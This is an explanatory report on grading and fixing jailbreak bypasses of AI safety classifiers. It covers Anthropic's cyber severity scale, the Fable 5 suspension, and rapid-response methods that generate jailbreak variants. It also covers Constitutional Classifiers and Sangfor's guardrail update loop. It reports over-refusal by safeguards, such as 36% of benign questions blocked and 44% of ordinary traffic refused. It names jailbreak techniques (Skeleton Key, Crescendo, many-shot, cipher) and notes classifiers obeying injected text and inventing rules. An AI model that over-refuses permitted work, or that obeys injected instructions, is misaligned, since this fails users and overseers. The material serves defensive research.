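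Capability gain concerns skill in attacking computers, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling language models. A bypass that takes a prompting specialist a week to operate, but then produces work that would impress a professional hacker, would score high for capability gain and low for ease.

The grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, grading stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it is taken from ordinary tutorials.

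Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers take over servers, to show how much the date of the assessment matters. The flaw was in Log4j, a logging tool built into many Java programs. In the first two of Anthropic's three cases, a bypass enables a model to find the flaw in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other model or tool could find it then, so the bypass gives attackers something new and gets a higher severity level. In the third case, a bypass enables a present-day model to find the same flaw. Attackers can now find it with any scanner, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0.

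Anthropic's draft allows graders to raise a bypass's provisional level but never to lower it. They may raise it if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. For example, a bypass that could find only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth because it works on a single vulnerability, but in December 2021 that flaw was enough to endanger servers around the world. Graders may also raise the level if no repair is likely soon, or if the bypass becomes materially worse when combined with another unrepaired one.

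The one-way rule makes it harder for a company to downgrade an embarrassing result, but it only applies after the graders have scored the axes. A company that wanted a low level could still give low scores at the start, especially for capability gain, where a zero ends the process. The draft is also unclear on whether graders can later raise a finding that scored zero there, for instance because it becomes dangerous when combined with another bypass.

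Another difficulty with adding up the scores is that a leak can raise the level overnight. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, so its total is lower than if it were public. The lower total makes sense as a guide to urgency, but maintainers who postpone the repair because of it may have to rush it if the technique leaks.

### The safety margin

Whether a bypass counts as serious also depends on what the classifier was meant to block. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

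| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
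| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A classifier can't reliably tell a dangerous request from a merely suspicious one, so Anthropic sets the boundary to also block a band of requests that are probably harmless. This band, called the safety margin, works like a lower threshold for blocking, because a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A slightly disguised dangerous request may then still be blocked, and an attacker who gets just past the boundary reaches only material that was unlikely to do harm.

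Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* called the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. In June 2026, seconds0 found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 benign academic questions, or 36%. The test was small and unreviewed and covered only one configuration, and its result can't be compared with the share of ordinary traffic that the classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company has since adjusted its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests.

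Anthropic uses the margin to sort bypasses into three groups. A minor bypass gets an answer from inside the margin, or sometimes from the ambiguous area just beyond it. A narrow harmful bypass unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Universal bypasses are the most serious. A wide margin leads to more reports of minor bypasses because the classifier blocks more harmless requests that users can find ways to get answered. An operator that doubled its margin might receive many more valid reports even though its product had become safer.

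### Choosing a response

If the classifier missed something that the written policy clearly prohibits, the maintainers need to change the classifier. If the policy is unclear, they need to settle it before retraining, because inconsistent labels will make the classifier inconsistent. The hobby forum, for example, would have to decide whether its policy prohibits free prediction games with no prizes before training its filter on them.

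A policy change can also allow more. Anthropic intends to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, so the boundary between its two dual-use categories moves as those models improve. If a report shows that a once-rare capability is now common, the maintainers could move it to a lower-risk category and block it less often.

Maintainers should sometimes leave a reported bypass unfixed. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent techniques that reveal Claude's standing instructions, which it publishes anyway. A minor bypass that gives an attacker no new capability may also not justify retraining, since every update can introduce new errors. The maintainers can store the example and reopen the case if someone later achieves more with the technique. Fraud reports that reach the cyber team need a different response, because Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud.

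### Fable 5 from launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic described as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 was for the public, so its safeguards had to prevent ordinary users from using those abilities.

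A well-known bypass hunter who calls himself Pliny the Liberator soon claimed that he had got around Fable 5's restrictions by using several AI agents together. Anthropic replied that this was not a true jailbreak because it had not got past the separate classifiers, according to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. VPNCentral described the public evidence as disputed, but the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days.

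Anthropic's reply identifies which safeguard failed, but it doesn't settle whether the answers were harmful, since the main model could in principle give dangerous help that the classifiers weren't designed to detect. To settle that, someone would have to reproduce the attempt and have an expert read the answers.

A different report led to the suspension. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the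 directive. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

In a note to clients titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

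### Why Anthropic called the finding minor

Anthropic compared Fable 5's answers with those of less capable models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It named eight models, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, that could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. If that is right, the capability gain was zero, and the finding would be CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic published the following month.

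Anthropic also said that the technique had only reached routine defensive work, which is inside the safety margin. The exploit code complicates this claim. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only the identification of minor, already known vulnerabilities. It lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, which it intends to block, so the classifier should have stopped the code based on its category alone. The code looks minor mainly because so many other models could write it.

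Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, supported Anthropic's reading after the company showed her the report. She said that Anthropic was not paying her. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), she said that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view a developer could not remove a model's ability to help with this without making it worse at repairing software. Techzine also judged the bypass minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but said it knew very little about the specifics.

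Anthropic did not publish how many tries each model needed or how much of the code the testers showed it. The list of models is long enough to make the main conclusion plausible, especially for the single exploit. But readers can't tell whether Fable 5 was faster or more reliable than the other models, and either could matter to an attacker searching a large program.

### The new classifier and its cost

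Anthropic called the finding minor but still worked with the government to train a new classifier against it. The company reported that this classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The precision of that figure depends on the number of trials, and the figure doesn't establish how well the classifier would block variants. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

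Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. CAISI had little obvious reason to favor Anthropic, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had sent the suspension letter. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also credited CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic attributed only the general judgment to CAISI.

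The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had already begun restoring Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations after the government's approval on 26 June.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't publish the size of the increase. Resilient Cyber's author triggered Fable 5's safeguards while looking for research papers about bypasses, and the product switched him to Opus 4.8. If other models provide the same help, the new classifier may have prevented little harm despite the extra refusals, though it did help get the product back on the market. The severity of a bypass is evidently only one influence on the response, and pressure from a government or a large customer can matter more.

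### Later reports about Fable 5

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. Researchers can submit any potential cyber bypass of the model, whereas Anthropic's older bounty is for universal bypasses. People who find a narrow bypass therefore have somewhere to send it, but grading also becomes more important because most reports will probably be minor. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, presents the CJS scale as the way to grade reports to this programme.

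Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It plans to deploy preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a bypass is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid. It has promised to notify the government of significant bypasses and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. A finding like Amazon's should then reach officials with a comparison of what other models can do.

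### Who should do the grading

The government had a reasonable case for caution on 12 June. The public had been using Fable 5 for three days, and only its safeguards separated it from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Officials had evidence that those safeguards could fail but no accepted scale for judging how badly. A narrow bypass can be the first sign of a broader one, and ruling that out takes time. But an order without a stated technical reason gave Anthropic nothing specific to test or repair, and it cut off defenders along with potential attackers.

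Leaving the decision to the developer has problems too. Anthropic sells Fable 5, and it also wrote the policy, chose the models for the comparison and decided which behaviours belonged in the safety margin. Each of these choices affects whether a bypass counts as minor. Anthropic's conclusion may well be correct, and Moussouris's assessment is some evidence that it is. But in FAR.AI's experience, developers often dispute the severity of outsiders' findings, and a company that loses money during a suspension has a strong reason to do so.

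A cross-industry scale only partly solves this. The Frontier Model Forum has released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cyber bypasses. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the forum's members, so the companies would still be grading with rules they wrote themselves. But they would all use the same rules, which would make it easier to notice if one graded its own product leniently.

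The framework resembles Anthropic's draft but scores each of its four components from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The top score for capability gain means the bypassed model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. For scope, the top score requires a technique to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. Capability gain also sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating, presumably so that a very powerful bypass doesn't look harmless just because it is secret, as it might if the scores were simply added. Developers should still deal with a finding that scores zero, using their ordinary policies and security ratings. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

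Some companies weigh other factors. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes a score based partly on how many models a technique affects, how reusable it is across harms, and how accurate its output is. A technique that works on ten companies' products but produces only what people can already get elsewhere might therefore rank high on 0DIN's score and low on Anthropic's.

Resilient Cyber predicts that any such scale will repeat some of the failures of CVSS. For years, US agencies set deadlines for repairing software largely by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected machine is. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since replaced those rules with a decision procedure that considers such circumstances. Similarly, a bypass that fools a customer-service chatbot may produce an embarrassing conversation, but could shut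 a company down if used on an agent that controls its servers. The developer can grade the technique, but only the business that deployed the model knows what the model can access.

He would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and he discloses that he is one of its founding members. The scale would still need independent graders. To check a developer's verdict on a bypass, they would need the exact input, access to the version it worked on, and permission to run the same tests on other companies' models.

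## From a few reported examples to a new detection pattern

Maintainers repairing a bypass often have only one example of it. The example combines a technique with a particular harmful request, and a classifier that learns to block only that text will miss the same technique when it carries a different request. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues studied how much a defender can do with so few examples.

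Defences designed to withstand every bypass had a poor record. Attackers had publicly broken even strong ones within hours of release, and a decade of research on similar attacks against image-recognition systems had brought little progress. The researchers therefore proposed accepting that some bypasses will succeed, watching for them, and blocking each technique soon after it appears.

### Proliferation

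All five updates they tested rely on proliferation, the generation of many variants of a reported bypass by machine. It works as follows:

1. The defender pairs the reported bypass with a different harmful request from a prepared list.
2. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in the main experiment, summarises the strategy behind the bypass.
3. The model writes a new bypass that keeps the strategy and structure but asks for the new harm. If the original took several messages, so does the variant.
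4. The defender repeats this until there are 1,000 attempts for each technique, spread evenly over the listed harms.

When the training examples apply the same technique to different requests, the classifier learns to recognize the technique. When a report concerns an unfamiliar harm, it makes more sense to keep the harm the same and vary the wording, as the hobby forum did with its euphemisms for a betting night.

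The number of variants made a large difference. The researchers copied the single reported example until it filled a training set of the same size. A classifier retrained on the copies still let 12% of attacks succeed, compared with about 1.3% after 1,000 proliferation attempts. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. The retrained classifier's attack success rate fell by about 40% between the weakest model they tried (8 billion parameters) and the strongest (405 billion), though not steadily. The other four defences barely benefited.

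Some variants were faulty. In one case, the model was supposed to write a bypass asking for a bomb made from household items, but it wrote a request for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. A classifier trained on that example would learn to block a harmless request. The training sets contained roughly 1,000 examples per technique, so the researchers seem to have kept nearly every attempt.

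Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards, because poor examples may make the classifier worse. They based this advice on their experience at Anthropic and had not tested all of it in controlled experiments. Checking the original report matters even more, because proliferation can turn one false report into a thousand false examples.

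### Five ways to store what a report teaches

The five updates use the same variants but store different things. Peng and colleagues did not time deployment, so the times below are rough estimates that exclude testing.

| Update | What the maintainers store | Time to deploy | Can people read it? | Can people withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules | Search patterns | Minutes for one rule, hours for thousands | Yes | One rule at a time |
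| Retrained classifier | New weights | Hours | No | Only the whole update |
| Classifier on embeddings | One weight for each number in an embedding | Minutes | No | Only the whole update |
| Retrieved examples | Bypasses and their embeddings | Minutes | Yes | One example at a time |
| Added suffix | Short texts to attach to requests | Minutes for one suffix, hours for thousands | Yes | One suffix at a time |

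A regular expression is a search pattern that can match many strings, such as any text in which "entry" is followed within three words by "token". Peng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one for every reported bypass and every variant. Software then checked that the expression ran, matched the bypass and didn't match any of a fixed set of harmless prompts. If the expression failed, Claude received the error and tried again, for up to five attempts in total. The filter blocks any prompt that matches at least one of the expressions that passed.

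These rules match characters and ignore meaning, so an attacker can avoid them by changing the wording or the encoding. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, likewise describes rules as transparent and needing few resources but weak against new forms of attack, while trained models generalise better. Errors also add up in large collections of rules. If each of 5,000 rules wrongly matches one harmless prompt in a million, and the errors don't overlap, the filter blocks 0.5% of harmless prompts. Yet a check against 6,000 harmless prompts would have less than a 1% chance of revealing any particular rule's error.

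**A retrained classifier.** The researchers retrained Llama Guard 2, a classifier with eight billion parameters, on 5,000 to 6,000 bypasses and an equal number of harmless prompts. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a matrix of original weights, the classifier uses

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

where A and B are narrow matrices whose shared dimension, r, was 8, and α is a scaling constant, here 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training changes about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

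Maintainers can restore the old classifier by removing the addition, but undoing what the addition learned from one bad report requires training again. They also can't find out what else has changed by reading the weights, so an error in a distant subject may go unnoticed until somebody tests that subject or a user complains.

**A classifier on embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that converts an embedding x into a probability:

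P(bypass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. To block fewer harmless prompts, it counted each one five times as much as a bypass. The calculation takes very little compute, but it can only use information that the embedding preserves. If the embedding mainly reflects a prompt's subject, a bypass about cooking may look much like an innocent question about cooking.

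Retrieving stored examples updates the classifier without changing its weights. For each new prompt, software finds the five stored bypasses with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the classifier's instructions as examples. A new report can take effect as soon as someone adds it to the store. The method fails if the search returns irrelevant examples. It also makes every check longer, and Llama Guard 2's limit of 8,192 tokens has to cover both the examples and the prompt being checked.

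In the last update, software attaches a suffix to the user's request rather than blocking it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the suffix, which is a short reminder about the main model's principles. The researchers kept a suffix if the main model then refused the known bypass and still answered a harmless prompt. For a new request, the system picks a suffix by searching its store for similar prompts.

A suffix works only if the main model follows it, so the maintainers would need to repeat their tests after changing that model. A harmless request that resembles a bypass will also receive the reminder, which may make the answer more cautious. Without proliferation, this defence beat both text rules and retraining, but adding 1,000 variants barely improved it.

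### What one example achieved

Peng and colleagues compared the updates on six published techniques:

- PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising a request until it works
- ReNeLLM, which embeds the request in an ordinary-looking task
- Skeleton Key, which persuades the model to give warnings instead of refusals
- Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance
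- Crescendo, which approaches the harmful subject over several messages
- Cipher, which encodes the request

The researchers took harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and used separate sets of 100 for training, for testing the same techniques, and for testing altered variants. The variants included a different code for the Cipher technique and more examples for many-shot jailbreaking. The main models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each with Llama Guard 2 checking its input. The defences received varying numbers of examples of each technique, up to 25. A separate language model judged whether attacks succeeded, and the researchers measured refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat.

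The retrained classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same techniques and more than 15-fold on the variants. Text rules cut it more than 15-fold on the same techniques, but they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effectiveness on the variants. Retrieved examples held up better, probably because a language model still made the final judgment. Retraining also caused the smallest increase in refusals.

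Even after a 15-fold reduction, a persistent attacker can still be likely to succeed. A technique that worked half the time before the update would still work about 3.3% of the time after it. An attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success, unless the operator noticed the blocked attempts and closed the account.

The refusal rate may be low partly because the harmless prompts used for training also came from WildChat. Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on that collection, so retraining may have taught it what WildChat prompts look like as well as how to recognise bypasses. Refusals could increase more for another service's users. The models are also old, and the researchers wrote the variants themselves. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design techniques that evade it.

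In their experiment, Peng and colleagues also assume that somebody detects successful bypasses after the model has answered. Even a very quick update comes too late if a single answer can do serious damage. The researchers consider their approach better suited to harms that require a long series of answers, or to attackers who first try a bypass on something minor.

Later work supports the claim that retraining itself can be quick. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier with only 137 million parameters, which takes little compute to update. The system measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from those of familiar safe and unsafe prompts, then uses the distant prompts for LoRA updates. It reached its best blocking rate on a new attack after a median of two update steps, compared with four for Llama Guard, although its slowest case took 38. After all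 the updates, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 on familiar kinds of prompts was 85%.

These are training steps, so they don't include the time people spend checking labels and testing the result. Human checks are important because an unfamiliar prompt may be harmless. Ming and colleagues at Sangfor likewise start an update only after confirming a failure, and AI agents then do much of the updating.

### Rewriting the policy behind the training data

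A report may reveal a missing subject or an ambiguous rule, which the maintainers can't repair by multiplying one example. They have to change the written policy instead, which in Constitutional Classifiers is the list of permitted and restricted content. Sharma and colleagues call this list a constitution. To update the classifier, maintainers edit it and generate new training data:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
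2. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the texts and applies known bypass techniques to them, sometimes several at once.
4. A language model reads descriptions of bypass techniques and writes further attacks.
5. The developers add ordinary harmless texts and train the classifiers.

If a bypass report reveals a new harm, the maintainers add a category to the constitution. For its betting problem, for example, the hobby forum could restrict "prediction events with paid entry" and permit quiz nights, charity raffles and free prediction games. If the report reveals a new technique, the maintainers add a description or transformation in steps 3 and 4, and the software applies it to harms across the whole constitution.

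The permitted list is important for limiting how often a classifier blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's constitution for chemical weapons explicitly permits the chemistry of cooking, batteries, perfume and fireworks. Without such categories, a classifier trained on the generated data might learn to flag chemistry in general.

Deleting a bad line from the constitution doesn't change the classifier's weights until the developers generate new data and retrain. The advantage over retraining on reported examples is that the maintainers have a written record of what they meant to block. Sharma and colleagues say they could adapt their classifiers quickly to weaknesses found during development, without collecting new data by hand. They had also tried training the main model to refuse successful attacks, but in early experiments the refusals didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary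 text to code.

#### Hours of testing and the cost in refusals

Anthropic tested a prototype in a bounty with about 183 active participants. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

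However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a chatbot useless to most of its users. The result mainly showed that strong protection was possible with a very high refusal rate. The best attacks also tended to exploit the automated grader. Participants reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or obtained very long answers that earned points because of their length.

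The researchers then built a practical version for chemical weapons by expanding the list of permitted content, generating more varied data and resetting the thresholds. This version increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests with attacks kept out of training, the model refused more than 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. Because those attacks were prepared in advance, the tests did not measure how well the model resists people who study a refusal and try something else.

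#### When new training data isn't enough

The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, was built partly to address bypasses that would have been hard to fix with more training examples. A classifier that reads only the answer can't reliably judge the coded answers described earlier. Attackers also scattered fragments of a harmful request through harmless text.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their joint check of request and answer with and without low-compute screening. They compared it with a re-creation of the older system that had a stricter limit on refusals. In the table, a bypass is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

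| System | Compute, older system = 100 | Serious bypasses found | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Joint check | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Joint check after screening by a smaller classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system, screening with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

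The saving in compute is large and easy to verify, but the improvement in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The bounty's questions and payments also changed between some of the tests.

No participant found a universal bypass of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, though experts outside the bounty had found universal bypasses of the preceding version with considerable effort and automated tools. Sharma and colleagues had already expected further weaknesses to emerge and called rapid response a useful complement to their classifiers.

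### Classifiers that read the policy

Some classifiers read a written policy each time they check a text, so the maintainers can change what they block without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that anyone can download. Each model receives the policy and the text, reasons about them, and returns a verdict. If the hobby forum used one, its maintainers could add a sentence about prediction events to the policy, and the new rule would apply to the next request.

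OpenAI uses a similar internal tool called Safety Reasoner. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it after learning more about the risks. Changing the policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. The reasoning takes a lot of compute, though, and in some launches safety checks used as much as 16% of the total. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner.

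OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In a test that gave the models several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every label right on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). One wrong label makes the whole text count as a failure, so a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent.

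#### Whether the classifier follows the change

A classifier may not apply the policy it is given. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave three models lists of rules and texts that violated them. They then deleted only the violated rules, so that the correct verdict changed to safe. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, even though it was designed to follow supplied policies.

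These models apparently relied partly on a general notion of harm, so deleting a rule that blocks too much may have little effect. Shuffling the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. The experiment covered small models and did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, so the failure rates may not apply to that model.

Li and colleagues tried to fix this by pairing each training example with a different list of rules and training the classifier to name the rule that a text violates. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on tests of policy-based classification and ran about 11 times faster than the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Naming the rule also helps maintainers investigate a wrong block, because they can see which rule to check first.

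Developers of image classifiers have faced the same problem. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) criticises earlier work for training and testing classifiers under one fixed policy, including a classifier advertised as configurable. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) instead tests the same image under policies that require different verdicts. Maintainers of text classifiers can similarly run a reported bypass and some similar harmless requests under the old and new policies to see whether the right verdicts change.

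Another weakness is that a classifier able to follow written instructions may also follow instructions in the text it is judging. Peng and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 blocked ordinary many-shot attacks until they added text aimed at the classifier. When OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, the larger one resisted attempts to hijack its instructions 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. Both did worse than the models OpenAI built them from. OpenAI does not intend them for chat, and the figures don't measure how often an attacker could change a classification, but they give maintainers a reason to test for it.

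The classifier's written reasoning also needs checking, because OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including rules that differ from the supplied policy. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the classifier applied the new sentence correctly.

### Choosing an update

For most urgent reports, maintainers should deploy a narrow, temporary rule first and retrain the classifier afterwards. The rule can start blocking copies of the reported text within minutes, and maintainers can delete it if it causes trouble. Retraining takes longer but is more likely to block reworded versions.

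When the hobby forum receives its report about "forecast clubs", its maintainers could block messages that combine that phrase with an entry fee. Blocking the phrase alone would also block messages from weather enthusiasts. The maintainers would test the rule on recent harmless messages before deploying it, and set it to expire after two weeks. They would record every match, since some will be new examples of the technique and others will be harmless messages that the retrained filter should allow.

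Meanwhile, they generate variants, check a sample by hand and retrain the filter. They then test it with the temporary rule switched off, because the rule would block some of the test messages and hide the filter's failures. If the new filter passes, they remove the rule. Leaving every temporary rule in place would eventually produce a long list that nobody understands, including rules that still cause false positives years after people stopped using the bypasses they were meant to block.

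Some bypass techniques have no distinctive wording for a rule to match. For example, a harmful conversation may develop gradually through messages that each look ordinary. In such cases, retrieved examples or a temporary policy change may be a better quick response than a rule. If a bypass could produce a catastrophic answer on the first try, developers may need to lower the blocking threshold or suspend the affected feature while they work on a fix, despite the extra refusals.

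Maintainers should also check whether the classifier missed the bypass. In Anthropic's bounty, Sharma and colleagues received one report of an apparent universal bypass. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Retraining would not have helped, but the developers could fix the error as an ordinary bug.

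## A complete update loop in production: Sangfor's guardrail, April to June 2026

Sangfor put a new version of its guardrail into production on 30 March 2026 and spent April to June updating it with a system called Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). In SESG, AI agents generate training data, check it, retrain the classifier and decide whether the result is good enough to release. Sangfor had to find failures in live traffic and release the fixes to customers, whereas Peng and colleagues already knew which inputs in their experiments were bypasses and never had to release an updated classifier.

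Ming and colleagues describe six rounds of updates in detail. Three dealt with bypass techniques: classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation. The other three dealt with subjects missing from the guardrail's training: false claims about which country a place belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor and the first author did the work there as an intern, so the reported results are a vendor's measurements of its own product. The team published its test sets, but outsiders would also need access to the guardrail to check its scores.

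The guardrail has 1.7 billion parameters, and Sangfor first trained it on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. For each text, it gives a verdict, a broad risk category and a short justification. The update loop covers only single requests, or a request with its answer, because nearly all of Sangfor's customer traffic takes that form. The loop therefore doesn't address bypasses that develop over several messages, such as Crescendo.

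### What starts a round

A round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a failure. For a new bypass technique, they gather at least 30 examples from customers, internal testing, research papers and security forums. They also describe how the technique works and what doesn't count as an instance of it. The description of classical Chinese rewriting, for example, excludes modern Chinese with a few archaic words added. The description for gambling counts a text as harmful if it helps or encourages someone to gamble, and as harmless if it analyses or discourages gambling.

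This takes the staff about two hours per round. Unlike the self-labelling detector that Piet and colleagues tested, SESG relies on people to judge a few dozen examples and decide where the boundary lies. Models then label the thousands of records that follow. The human check also makes it harder for attackers to trigger a round with false reports.

Customers bring most of the missing subjects to Sangfor's attention. SESG also searches the traffic for conversations unlike anything in the training data. It converts each conversation x into an embedding φ(x) and calculates a novelty score from the k most similar training examples, with k set to 10:

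s(x) = (1/k) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The sum runs over those ten examples, x′. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and gets smaller as they diverge. If the ten cosines average 0.85, the novelty score is 0.15. Because the score averages ten neighbours, one chance match won't give an unusual conversation a low novelty score.

To set the threshold, the software scores every training example against all the others and takes the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of the examples exceed. It recalculates the threshold automatically after each update. But even traffic that closely resembled the training data would exceed the threshold about 1% of the time, or about 1,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100,000. SESG therefore groups the flagged conversations by similarity and shows the staff only clusters of at least 30. The staff decide whether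 each cluster reflects a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

A harm that appears in only a few conversations won't reach the staff this way. The search may also become less useful for subjects already covered in the training data. Once the data include many messages about gambling, a new kind of gambling request may look familiar even if the classifier gets it wrong. Ming and colleagues report no separate test of the novelty score, so it isn't clear how many failures it has found.

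### From 30 examples to 4,000 records

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 then generate about 4,000 records, usually 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless in each of Chinese and English. Using several models adds variety, and it matters less if one model refuses to write some of the examples.

If the report concerns a technique, the models derive rewriting rules from the examples. They then apply those rules to plain requests from a pool of over 100,000 that the staff have already labelled. Harmless requests remain harmless when rewritten, so the classifier can't tell them from harmful ones by form alone.

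If the report is about a new subject, the models write new messages about it and vary the details. All of the harmless records are near-boundary examples, such as advice on giving up gambling. If they were about unrelated subjects, the classifier could separate harmful records from harmless ones by checking whether a text mentioned gambling.

Software checks each record's format, and a language model checks its label. Asking the model in general terms whether a text is harmful works badly, because a betting guide and a warning about betting use much the same words. SESG therefore builds two sets of instructions from the staff's description, one for finding innocent texts among the records labelled harmful and one for finding disguised harm among those labelled harmless.

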